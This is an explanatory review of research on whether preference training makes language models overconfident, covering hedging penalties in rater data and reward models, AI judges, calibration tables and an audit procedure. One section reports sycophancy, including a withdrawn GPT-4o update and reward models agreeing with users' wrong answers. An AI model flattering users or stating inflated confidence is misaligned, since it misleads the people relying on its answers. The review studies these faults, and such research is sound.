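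Some hedges would remain and still be informative. Suppose a model gets 70% of questions right, and before training it hedges on 30% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. Multiplying the odds of hedging by 0.13 leaves hedges on about 5% of the right answers and 35% of the wrong ones. A hedged answer is now more likely to be wrong than before, but most wrong answers are no longer hedged. The accuracy of unhedged answers falls from 89% to 77%, even though the model still gets 70% of all questions right.

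### What raters chose

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, looked for a preference for confident answers by searching for hedges and strengtheners in the chosen and rejected texts of four public comparison datasets. The datasets covered summaries, answers based on web searches, general instructions, and conversations that raters had judged for helpfulness and harmlessness.

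| | Share of chosen texts | Share of rejected texts | How often a text with this wording was the chosen one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hedges | 4.47% | 5.02% | 47.1% |
| Strengtheners | 2.72% | 2.95% | 48.0% |

(The last column follows from the other two, since every comparison has one chosen and one rejected text.)

Confident and hedged wording were both slightly more common in rejected texts, so raters didn't reward confident wording. In head-to-head comparisons, hedged texts won 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than confidently worded ones. Zhou and colleagues conclude that raters are biased against uncertainty rather than in favor of certainty.

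These effects are about as small as the one in the worked example. Plain texts won about 54.5% of the time if "9% less often" is a difference in percentage points, or about 52% if it is a ratio. If it is a ratio, the model in the example would end up hedging 28% of the time instead of 12%. One of the four datasets has "synthetic" in its name, so people may not have made all of its choices.

Zhou and colleagues then tested an open reward model trained on these datasets by OpenAssistant, a volunteer project. They had it score replies to questions such as "What is the capital of X?" Plain statements averaged 4.03, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Taken literally, the gap between plain statements and hedges implies that raters would choose the plain version 99.7% of the time, far more often than they did.

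However, the replies in this test were only openers, such as "I think it's," with no answer attached. Such fragments would be rare in the training data, and scores for unfamiliar text can be erratic. The test shows how this model ranked the three kinds of opener, but it is weak evidence of how large the penalty would be on a complete answer.

When Zhou and colleagues asked language models for an answer and an indication of certainty, preference-trained models in the GPT-3 and Llama 2 families used more strengtheners than hedges, while base models used more hedges. In the GPT-3 family, a version that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning also used more hedges. This suggests that preference training reversed the pattern, although OpenAI's versions may have differed in other ways too.

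Preference training increased the use of strengtheners relative to hedges even though raters favored neither. This can happen because the prompts pushed the models to use one or the other. If the reward is somewhat low for strengtheners and lower still for hedges, the formula above shifts the balance toward strengtheners. Without such a prompt, the models used any marker of certainty in only about 5% of answers. Zhou and colleagues found that users read answers without markers as confident, so removing hedges makes a model sound surer even if it never says "certainly."

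These results describe models from 2023. The habit may also have sources other than raters' choices. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) also counted confidence words in pretraining text and in four sets of example answers, both of which shape a model before any rater compares its output.

### The same answer with a different confidence score

Counts can't distinguish a dislike of hedging from a dislike of the answers that happen to contain hedges. Leng and colleagues avoided this problem by attaching different confidence scores to identical answers. They took answers from RewardBench, a public test for reward models that pairs a better ("chosen") answer with a worse ("rejected") one. Low scores were random whole numbers from 0 to 3, and high scores were random whole numbers from 7 to 10.

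| Condition | Answers compared | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original pair | Chosen and rejected, no scores | Chosen answer usually got the higher reward |
| Reversed confidence | Chosen with a low score, rejected with a high score | Rejected answer got the higher reward much more often than before |
| Good answer only | The same chosen answer with a high and a low score | High score consistently earned more |
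| Bad answer only | The same rejected answer with a high and a low score | High score consistently earned more |

The table describes a conventional reward model and a DPO-trained model, which can serve as a reward model because its probabilities imply a score for each answer. Other reward models showed the same bias to varying degrees. The bias weakened but didn't disappear when the researchers removed an instruction they had added to explain the 0-to-10 scale.

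Favoring high confidence on a good answer is reasonable, so the last row matters most. Even there, a rejected answer isn't necessarily wrong. One example explains how to detail a car by washing, vacuuming, polishing and waxing it. This seems like decent advice, and "Confidence: 2" would be too low for it.

The source of this bias is also unclear. Comparison data rarely contain confidence scores, so raters had few chances to teach the reward models to favor high ones. The models may instead have learned from ordinary text that high ratings tend to accompany good things. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that reward models can push a language model toward overconfidence, but weaker evidence that the bias came from raters' preferences.

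### Newer reward models

Reward models still score answers lower for expressing doubt. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions with known answers, including school mathematics and general knowledge. One was the OpenAssistant model that Zhou and colleagues had used, and the other four were recent models near the top of a public ranking. Each answer had a hedged version, which began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is," and a plain version, which began "The answer is."

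A reward model should score an unhedged right answer highest, followed by a hedged right answer, a hedged wrong answer and an unhedged wrong answer. The models mostly scored unhedged wrong answers above hedged ones. On the mathematics questions, the top-ranked model, Skywork-Llama-8B, scored the unhedged version of a wrong answer higher 99.3% of the time.

That figure shows that the penalty is consistent, but not that it is large. A reward model that had perfectly learned the 55% preference in the worked example would score the plain version 0.20 higher every time, so it would favor that version in 100% of such pairs.

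Comparing a hedged right answer with a plain wrong one better shows the size of the penalty for hedging, because the penalty changes the ranking only if it outweighs the value of being right. With the hedge added, the reward models ranked the right answer first less often, by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop was 9.4 points for the older OpenAssistant model and 22.6 to 30.6 points for the newer ones. On the mathematics questions, all five models scored the plain wrong answer above the hedged right one more than half the time.

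Among the exceptions, a model from the Allen Institute for AI scored the hedged version of wrong answers higher 63% of the time on one set of general-knowledge questions. Fein and colleagues also labeled answers as "low," "medium" or "high" confidence and measured whether a reward model's preferred label correlated with its ability to pick the right answer. The correlation ranged from about zero to 0.35, so the better models' preference for high confidence was at least weakly related to that ability.

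Part of the penalty might be for the extra words. The hedged version is several words longer, and Fein and colleagues found that the newer models also gave lower scores to padded correct answers. The older model, which strongly favored padded answers, had the smallest hedging penalty. But the padded answers were more than twice as long as the originals, so it isn't clear that a single phrase adds enough length to have much effect.

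The wording of a hedge also matters. Gaertig and Simmons's participants disliked wording close to "I'm not entirely sure" in advisers but didn't mind "there's about a 70% chance," so a penalty on the first phrase might not extend to the second.

### AI raters

Developers and researchers also ask language models to judge answers directly, because this is cheaper than paying people. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five such judges, all models from 2023 or 2024. In one task, a judge was given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and had to decide whether the candidate answer was correct. The study added hedges or strengtheners without changing the content.

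The results for right answers written by GPT-4 varied enormously between judges:

| Judge | Plain answers accepted | With strengtheners | With hedges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 90.1% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 94.4% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% | 77.9% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 91.2% | 73.7% |

Every judge except GPT-4 Turbo preferred plain answers most, then strengthened ones, then hedged ones. Zhou and colleagues found the same order in a reward model. In a second task, the judges chose between a right and a wrong response to an instruction. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both were plain and 88.3% when only the right one was hedged. Larger models were generally less affected.

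In a further test, Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. It preferred the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time, but only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to them. If developers choose between models using such judgments, a model can lose just because its answers are hedged. The judges in this study are now old, though, and its results may not hold for current ones.

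People did much better at the first task. Nine people judged 100 answers in plain, strengthened or hedged form, with three people assigned to each form. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for strengthened ones and 87.0% for hedged ones. A study this small could easily miss a difference of a few points, but not one close to the 47-point drop for Llama 3 8B.

This suggests that people can ignore hedges when they have the right answer in front of them and only have to judge correctness. Raters who produce training data often aren't given the right answer, and checking facts takes time. They also usually have to decide which answer is better overall.

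### Do people dislike doubt or worse answers?

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, studied raters who had no answer key. They used hidden instructions to make language models respond either authoritatively or with caution and uncertainty. Separate groups of crowdworkers then rated the quality of the 1,500 outputs, marked their errors and judged their assertiveness.

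Assertiveness and quality ratings were strongly correlated (0.68), and the cautious outputs got the lowest ratings. Crowdworkers also missed more factual errors in assertive outputs. In a sample the researchers checked themselves, the cautious outputs had fewer factual errors than ordinary ones, probably because they were shorter and made fewer claims, but the crowdworkers thought they had more.

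So tone distorted the raters' view of the facts. But the study can't show that raters disliked doubt itself, because the instructions changed more than the tone. They told the model to respond as if it were unfamiliar with the topic, and the share of outputs that refused to answer rose from 3.5% to 24%. (The comparison of errors left out the refusals.) When asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about that and explained how to make regular gin. A rater may mark this answer down only because it lacks the recipe for sloe gin.

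Refusals could also explain some of the hedging penalty in the older datasets. In an earlier part of the same study, refusing a reasonable request lowered overall ratings more than any other fault, including factual errors. A text containing "I'm not sure" is probably more likely than average to leave the question unanswered.

*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analyzed a larger collection of ratings, in which 1,396 people scored 29,347 answers from 1 to 100 in late 2023. Each person saw up to four models' answers to the same question. Length, formatting and, again, refusal language were at least as strongly associated with the ratings as text-based measures of the qualities the survey had asked about, such as factuality. If hedged texts also tend to differ from plain ones in these features, a simple count of chosen and rejected texts could make raters seem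 to dislike doubt when they were reacting to a refusal or an awkward length.

It can be rational to think less of a hedged answer, since a hedge is supposed to be a warning. In a puzzle experiment with 210 people, *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) found that participants judged hedged messages less likely to be correct. But participants also got better at telling right moves from wrong ones when the researchers used their knowledge of the right answers to place the hedges. Hedges based on the model's own uncertainty, which was a weak guide to its errors, had no similar benefit.

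*Why Bother Me Again?* (2026) summarizes an earlier experiment on AI search answers with a similar result. First-person hedges made people less confident in the model's answer and less willing to act on it, but made their own answers more accurate. If raters give higher scores to answers they trust more, training on those scores could remove hedges that help people answer accurately.

Clumsy wording may be part of the problem. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, trained models to give confidence scores and then rewrote the scores as varied, natural-sounding hedges. Human evaluators, judging qualities such as naturalness and helpfulness, preferred these answers to those of the strongest competing method 96% of the time on average. Both methods expressed uncertainty, so the comparison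 shows that people care a great deal about how a model hedges but doesn't show whether they prefer hedged answers to plain ones.

A cleaner test would show raters the same answers with only the confidence words changed, and report the results separately for right and wrong answers. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) used a similar design for explanations with and without errors, swapping words such as "might" and "definitely." It cites earlier research in which confident tones raised trust even in wrong answers. Trusting an answer is probably related to choosing it in a comparison, but the two aren't the same.

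### What a 55% preference might mean

Even a well-measured preference can be hard to interpret. If raters choose the plain version 55% of the time, every rater might slightly prefer it, or one in ten might always choose it while the others pick at random. The reward model learns the same gap of 0.20 in both cases, and training amplifies it in the same way.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should find out whether raters' choices reflect real opinions before training on the data. People often answer questions on which they have no real opinion, and small details of wording or the order of the options can affect their choice. The researchers recommend repeating some comparisons and varying the presentation to see whether a rater's choices are stable.

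Their examples concern harm and values, not hedging, but the effects were large. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority's verdict about harm for 18.6% of prompts. If a preference for unhedged answers came mostly from hurried raters with no view about hedging, it would be a poor reason to train a model to stop expressing doubt.

### Agreeing with the user

Sycophancy, meaning flattery or excessive agreement with the user, is a different way of pleasing an audience. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days of release because the model had become too flattering and agreeable. This episode doesn't show that the model stated its answers with too much confidence, though people often cite it as an example of what happens when a model learns to please.

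A model can be sycophantic or overconfident without being both. If a user says that the capital of Australia is Sydney, the reply "You may well be right" is sycophantic but hedged, while "No, it's definitely Melbourne" is overconfident but not sycophantic.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) analyzed 15,000 human comparisons of answers to find the source of sycophancy. It used a language model to label features of each answer, including agreement with the user's stated or implied views. Chen and colleagues summarize this research as showing that people prefer answers that agree with them. The study cautions that its separate estimates for the two kinds of agreement may be unreliable because the two kinds were too closely correlated.

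Fein and colleagues tested the same five reward models for both faults. To test for sycophancy, they used only questions that a reward model could answer correctly by itself, then had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Drop in choosing the right answer when it is hedged | Agreement with a user's wrong answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 9.4 points | 63% |
| Allen AI Llama 8B | 22.6 points | 58% |
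| Skywork Qwen 8B | 23.1 points | 24% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 27.1 points | 31% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 30.6 points | 43% |

The model with the smallest hedging penalty was the most sycophantic, so a low score for one fault doesn't rule out the other. Five models are too few to establish a general pattern, but the two faults also responded differently to attempts to fix them. Fein and colleagues removed most of the hedging penalty by deleting a single direction from a reward model's internal representation of the text. The same technique couldn't reduce agreement with users who were wrong without also reducing agreement with users who were right or causing other problems.

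## Does preference training make models overconfident?

Preference training probably makes models somewhat more confident, but it doesn't explain most of the measured overconfidence. In the closest before-and-after comparison, one model's stated confidence already averaged about 94% before any preference training, although only 55% of its answers were right. Training without human raters can raise stated confidence just as high.

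As with the 20% rain forecasts, the error is easier to find than its cause. Few studies compare the same model just before and just after preference training. Many instead compare a base model with the chat model a company released, which has usually been through several kinds of post-training.

### The first reports

The concern goes back to two reports about token probabilities. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) mainly studied base models and found them well calibrated, but it also looked briefly at preference-trained ones. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) then showed worse calibration after RLHF than before.

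Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, found that RLHF also generally worsened the calibration of token probabilities in Llama 2 70B, an open model from Meta. They suggest that reinforcement learning encourages a model to concentrate probability on the answers people prefer, rather than assign probabilities that match how often each answer is right.

They then asked five preference-trained models to give a percentage confidence with each answer. They also sampled ten answers to each question and used the share that agreed with the most common one as a stand-in for the model's internal probability. Each cell below gives the ECE of that share, followed by the ECE of the stated percentage.

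| Model | Trivia (TriviaQA) | Science exams (SciQ) | Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) | 0.140 / 0.068 | 0.256 / 0.234 | 0.451 / 0.389 |
| GPT-4 | 0.078 / 0.024 | 0.219 / 0.201 | 0.445 / 0.350 |
| Claude 1 | 0.074 / 0.049 | 0.216 / 0.265 | 0.432 / 0.440 |
| Claude 2 | 0.089 / 0.072 | 0.181 / 0.204 | 0.409 / 0.345 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 0.151 / 0.071 | 0.266 / 0.196 | 0.405 / 0.386 |

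The stated percentage was better calibrated in 12 of the 15 cases. It was still far off on the misconceptions, where every model's error was at least 0.345.

These findings are compatible. The GPT-4 report compared token probabilities before and after preference training, while Tian and colleagues mostly compared token probabilities with stated percentages at a single stage of training. Suppose preference training raises the average error of a model's token probabilities from 3 points to 15, and the trained model's stated percentages are off by 8 points. The stated percentages are then more accurate than the token probabilities, but they might have been off by 4 points before training, or by 20. Tian and colleagues tested the closed models only in their released form, so their table can't show whether preference training made stated percentages better or worse.

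### Base models and released models

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, also measured confidence by sampling. They grouped answers with the same meaning and used the largest group's share as the model's confidence, so a model that answers "Paris" or "It's Paris" seven times out of ten has 70% confidence. They tested models with 0.5 billion to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions. Base models were reliably well calibrated only when they answered in a single word or a sentence, and post-trained models weren't reliably well calibrated in any answer style.

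Their explanation starts from the way base models learn. Suppose that on a set of questions with two possible answers, a model gives its favorite 70% and is right 60% of the time. Its average logarithmic penalty is

$$-0.6\log 0.7 - 0.4\log 0.3 \approx 0.696$$

Lowering the 70% to 60% would cut the penalty to 0.673. Prediction training minimizes this penalty, so it should make an easy improvement like this. Reinforcement learning instead maximizes a reward, which doesn't necessarily fall when the model's probabilities are too extreme.

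Base models, which have had no preference training, also lost their calibration when they reasoned step by step before answering. This is consistent with the theory, which expects calibration only when a model can tell before it starts reasoning how likely it is to reach each answer. That is hard to do before working the problem out. Some of the miscalibration of current reasoning models may therefore come from the reasoning itself.

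*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* separated post-training from the chat format, meaning the hidden markers that divide a conversation into the user's turns and the assistant's. It used multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and read off the probability that each model gave to each of the four letters. These are the resulting ECEs:

| Model | Base | Post-trained, no chat format | Post-trained, chat format |
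| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 13 points and the chat format another 2.7. The increase from post-training ranged from 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma, so the details of a company's training method seem to matter a great deal. The design can't show which part of post-training caused the increase, because the post-trained versions had been through imitation training as well as preference training.

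The Qwen3 rows also conflict with Tao and colleagues' finding that post-trained Qwen3 models are better calibrated than their base versions. Both results could be right, since measured confidence depends heavily on the prompt and the questions. But a claim that post-training always harms calibration is too strong.

The study also tested the models' stated confidence. ECE for stated percentages averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the post-trained ones in the chat format. The models rated all four options separately, and only one in four was right, so these figures don't describe the answers the models would have chosen. A model that gave every option 86% would have an ECE of 0.61. That would be a serious fault, since four competing answers can't all be 86% likely, but a user who sees only the chosen answer might face a much smaller error.

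Models also reported more confidence in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The study showed them the same answer either in the assistant's turn, as if they had written it, or in the user's turn. Average confidence was higher for answers in the assistant's turn, by 18 points when the models gave percentages and by 27 points when they chose from a scale of words. It was higher for all six models, though the larger Llama's percentages rose by only 1.5 points.

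Flattery would produce the opposite result, since a model trained to agree with users should be more confident in an answer that the user supplied. Imitation may be a better explanation. In the examples that models learn from, the assistant's turn usually contains a good answer, so a model could learn that whatever appears there is probably right.

### The same models before and after

Leng and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of preference training. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B trained only by imitation, then applied PPO. They asked the models to answer six sets of questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 0 to 10.

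They also ran a variant in which a quarter of the single-turn training prompts asked for such a confidence score. In ordinary PPO, the reward model rarely receives responses with confidence scores, but here it could reward high ones directly. The table gives the results for Llama 3 8B when it answered without step-by-step reasoning. AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores would give an AUC of 0.5 on average.

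| Questions | ECE before | ECE after PPO | ECE after PPO with ratings | AUC before | AUC after PPO | AUC after PPO with ratings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| School mathematics | 0.861 | 0.884 | 0.895 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Science exams | 0.093 | 0.068 | 0.096 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| Common sense | 0.208 | 0.173 | 0.222 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Common misconceptions | 0.461 | 0.425 | 0.548 | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
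| Counting objects | 0.505 | 0.508 | 0.497 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.431 | 0.408 | 0.495 | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Leng and colleagues' table gives little support to their claim that ordinary PPO degraded calibration. Across tests with and without step-by-step reasoning, Llama's ECE fell in 9 of 12 comparisons. Mistral's ECE changed by less than 2 points in most comparisons and rose more often than it fell. Llama's AUC mostly fell when the model answered directly and mostly rose when it reasoned first. A DPO-trained version of a released Mistral model had higher ECE than the original in six comparisons and lower ECE in six.

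Preference training also made Llama more accurate, so its ECE could fall even if it became more confident. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. Adding the published ECE and accuracy therefore gives a rough estimate of Llama's average stated confidence.

| Llama 3 8B, average of 12 tests | Accuracy | ECE | Implied average confidence |
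| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before preference training | 55% | 0.39 | 94% |
| After PPO | 59% | 0.35 | 95% |
| After PPO with ratings | 59% | 0.40 | 99% |

By this estimate, PPO raised Llama's confidence in all 12 tests, but only by about 1 point on average. Accuracy rose by about 4 points, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank. DPO raised Mistral's implied confidence by about 0.6 points. This fits Leng and colleagues' separate finding that, on common-sense questions, confidence scores were more concentrated at the top of the scale after PPO or DPO.

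The variant with ratings gives much clearer evidence. Once the reward model could see the scores, Llama gave nearly every answer the maximum score. Its AUC without step-by-step reasoning fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, so the scores no longer helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones. When Leng and colleagues kept the rating prompts but used a reward model retrained to favor high scores only on good answers, ECE without step-by-step reasoning was lower on all six sets of questions. The reward model was the main change, so this is good evidence that the original model's bias toward high scores caused the overconfidence in that experiment.

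It is less certain whether the reward model's preference for high confidence came from people, because the comparisons it was trained on rarely contain confidence scores. Ordinary PPO also had little room to make overconfidence worse, since the model's average confidence was already 94% and could rise by at most 6 points.

### Rival causes

Several other things could make a model overconfident, and each should leave a different trace.

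| Possible cause | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Raters or reward models like confidence | Stated confidence rises most when the reward model can see it |
| Models imitate confident text | Stated confidence is too high before preference training |
| Probability collapses onto one preferred answer | Token probabilities become extreme even if nobody rewards confident wording |
| Tests reward guessing | Models answer when they should decline, but could still state honest percentages |
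| Training rewards only correctness | Confidence rises in training that involves no raters |

Models may be overconfident because they imitate human text. People seldom write "I'm 35% sure" next to an answer, so a model that copies them has few examples of low percentages to draw on. Llama's 94% before PPO fits this explanation well. So does the base version of Qwen2.5 7B in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025). When asked for answers and confidence scores, it got only 40% of one set of questions right, but its accuracy and ECE imply an average confidence of about 93%. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites earlier research that attributes much of the miscalibration to instruction tuning and machine-written training examples.

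Imitation doesn't have to cause overconfidence, though. *Know When You're Wrong* further trained Qwen3 4B, an already post-trained model, in three ways on the same data. It measured confidence on some tasks as the probability the model gave to the label it chose, and on others as the probability it gave to "Yes" when asked whether its own answer was correct.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUC |
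| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Imitation | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| Reinforcement learning | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

Imitation nearly eliminated the error in this study, where the model learned to predict correct labels and judgments of its own answers on the same tasks that were then tested. Copying fluent prose from the internet doesn't teach a model to do this, so the effect of imitation seems to depend on what the model imitates.

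The study concludes that reinforcement learning and DPO cause overconfidence, but in this experiment both slightly reduced ECE. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the results mainly show that further training didn't correct the miscalibration from the earlier round. DPO made the model a little worse at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, but that can't reflect human taste, because the preferred answers were the correct ones.

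**Collapse.** Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, argue that preference training concentrates too much probability on one answer. If 60% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, a model that matched them would write A 60% of the time. But full optimization raises the raters' odds to the power 1/β, as in the hedging example. If the starting model was equally likely to write either and β is 0.1, the odds of A become

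$$\left(\frac{0.6}{0.4}\right)^{1/0.1} \approx 58$$

which is a probability of about 98%. Xiao and colleagues think this habit carries over to multiple-choice questions, where the model puts nearly everything on one letter whether or not it is right. None of the raters has to like confident language for this to happen. They only have to agree slightly more often than not on which answer is better.

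The paper's evidence comes from four open models trained with RLHF or DPO, with expected calibration errors from 0.142 to 0.201. These models were chosen partly because they were poorly calibrated, so the figures don't show how common the problem is. Flattening all of a model's probabilities by a single factor removed between 42% and 60% of the error. This suggests that roughly half of the error comes from probabilities being too extreme overall, and the rest from something less uniform.

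*Know When You're Wrong* gives an example of sharpening. On trivia questions, Qwen3 4B's confidence was below 10% for 25% of its answers, above 90% for about 69%, and in between for less than 6%. Its accuracy was 54%. This pattern resembles that of the forecaster Dan, who said only 0% or 100%. A general push toward sounding sure should have raised the low confidence values too, so sharpening is a different effect.

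Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know." A model with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average by guessing and nothing by declining to answer. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* cites Kalai and colleagues (2025) for the point that training favors giving an answer, even a wrong one, over admitting ignorance.

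This explains why models answer questions they should decline, but it doesn't fully explain inflated percentages. A model could guess and state 10% confidence without losing any points. The scoring gives it no incentive to either report its confidence accurately or exaggerate it.

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks can produce overconfidence in a similar way. Suppose a model gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and another 30%. If it writes each answer as often as it is likely to be right, it averages 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 points per question. If it always writes the first, it averages 0.70, so training pushes it to do that. Its sampled answers then agree 100% of the time but are right 70% of the time, which makes it look overconfident by 30 percentage points even though always writing the first answer maximizes its reward.

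That argument applies to token probabilities and sampled answers, but Damani and colleagues found that stated confidence rises as well. They trained the Qwen2.5 7B base model to answer questions using a set of paragraphs, some of which lacked the necessary facts. They rewarded only correct answers and used no raters or reward model. They didn't ask the model for its confidence until testing.

| Test | Accuracy before → after | ECE before → after | Implied average confidence |
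| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind of questions as in training | 40% → 63% | 0.53 → 0.37 | 93% → 100% |
| Six other sets of questions | 53% → 54% | 0.40 → 0.46 | 93% → 100% |

Expected calibration error (ECE) improved on the familiar questions only because accuracy rose closer to the model's confidence. On the unfamiliar questions, accuracy barely changed, so the higher confidence increased ECE. AUC fell from 0.54 to 0.50 in both tests. A second run on mathematics problems showed the same pattern: ECE fell from 0.39 to 0.26 on mathematics and rose from 0.45 to 0.49 elsewhere.

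The model trained with no audience to please ended up fully confident in nearly everything, almost exactly like Leng and colleagues' variant. An auditor who saw only the final models couldn't tell which one had learned from a reward model that scored confident answers higher. It isn't obvious why stated confidence rose when nothing rewarded it. The model may have learned to commit to an answer while reasoning, and then rated its confidence as if the question were settled.

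### Better results

Some post-trained models are well calibrated on some questions. *Know When You're Wrong* measured ECEs of 0.016 to 0.086 for GLM-4 9B, an open Chinese model, on four multiple-choice and classification tasks, but 0.315 on trivia without reference documents. GPT-4's stated percentages had an ECE of 0.024 on trivia and 0.350 on common misconceptions. Because calibration can vary this much within a single model, an estimate of a model's overconfidence is meaningful only for a specified set of questions.

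Xiao and colleagues left Meta's official Llama 3.1 8B out of their experiments because they found it decently calibrated. But in the comparison of base and post-trained models, its chat version had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.167, which is too high to count as decent calibration, so whether a model is an exception depends on the test used.

Reinforcement learning can also make confidence more useful in some respects. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) compared several kinds of post-training for reasoning models. Partway through the reasoning, confidence was more useful in models trained by imitation, where it helped in deciding when to stop. Once the reasoning was complete, it was most useful in models trained by reinforcement learning, so discarding their low-confidence attempts improved the final answers. This result is evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning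 simply destroys information about uncertainty, although confidence can rank attempts well and still be much too high.

Recent small reasoning models still state high confidence almost always. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) sampled ten answers per mathematics question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the answers had a stated confidence below 50%, and wrong answers also got high scores. All three models had been through post-training, so these results don't identify the cause of the high confidence.

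### How much is due to human preference?

Human preference probably explains only a small part of the overconfidence in models' stated scores. Llama 3 8B was overconfident by about 39 points before PPO, and PPO added roughly 1 point to its confidence. Even when the reward model's input included the scores, PPO added only 5 or 6 points, because the scores reached the top of the scale. In that case, preference training harmed the scores' usefulness more than their average, because when a model rates every answer 10 out of 10, its scores no longer distinguish good answers from bad ones.

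Errors in token probabilities are harder to attribute to one kind of training. Post-training as a whole added about 13 points of error across the six open models, but imitation, preference training and rewards for correctness could each have contributed. Any error from preference training may come from collapse, which would happen even if raters didn't care how confident an answer sounded. It is therefore much safer to attribute the error to the training method than to raters' preference for confident answers.

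The case that raters' preferences make models overconfident is strongest for words that express confidence. Raters see hedges and choose hedged answers slightly less often. Zhou and colleagues found more strengtheners than hedges in preference-trained models, but more hedges than strengtheners in base models. None of the before-and-after comparisons above checked ordinary hedges against accuracy, so they could have missed the effect where raters' preferences matter most.

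Most of the controlled evidence comes from models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. The closed models that Tian and colleagues tested date from 2023. The largest current models have had far more reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, which could have made them better at judging their own answers or pushed their confidence closer to 100%.

A developer could settle much of this with one experiment. The developer would start with a model trained only by imitation, then train three copies of it with the same prompts and algorithm but different rewards. The first copy's reward model would learn from raters' ordinary choices. The second copy's would learn from pairs that researchers had balanced so that hedged and plain answers won equally often. The third copy would be rewarded only for correctness. If overconfidence came mainly from raters' tastes, the first copy would be clearly more overconfident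 than the other two. If all three were about equally overconfident, raters' tastes would have had little effect.

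## Can a model's stated percentages be audited like rain forecasts?

A model's stated percentages can mostly be audited like rain forecasts. An auditor can compare them with the model's share of right answers, much as Bickel and Kim compared rain forecasts with rain, using the same formulas. But the event being predicted is "my answer is correct", and how often it happens depends on the model's own skill. Small changes to the prompt can also change the percentages a lot. Questions about future events avoid some of these problems, but the best-known live forecasting tests mainly report accuracy scores, which don't show directly whether a model's percentages are too high.

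### The procedure

1. Choose the questions, and write down what counts as a right answer, before seeing any replies.
2. Fix one prompt that asks for an answer and the probability that it is correct.
3. Record every refusal and every reply without a usable percentage.
4. Grade the answers without looking at the percentages.
5. Draw the reliability diagram, with the number of answers and a 99% band for each stated percentage.
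6. Split the Brier score into its parts, and compare it with the score for stating the model's overall accuracy every time.

Suppose an auditor asks 450 questions. The model declines 50 and answers the other 400.

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | 99% band if calibrated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 95% | 100 | 90 | 90% | 89% to 100% |
| 90% | 200 | 156 | 78% | 84.5% to 95.5% |
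| 70% | 100 | 54 | 54% | 58% to 82% |
| All | 400 | 300 | 75% | |

For the 200 answers given 90%, the standard deviation is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 200), or 2.1 percentage points, so the band extends 5.5 points to each side. The observed 78% is far below it, which shows overconfidence. The 95% answers are less clear. Their share right is inside the band, so good calibration remains possible there. (That band comes from exact binomial probabilities, because 100 answers are too few for the bell curve at 95%.)

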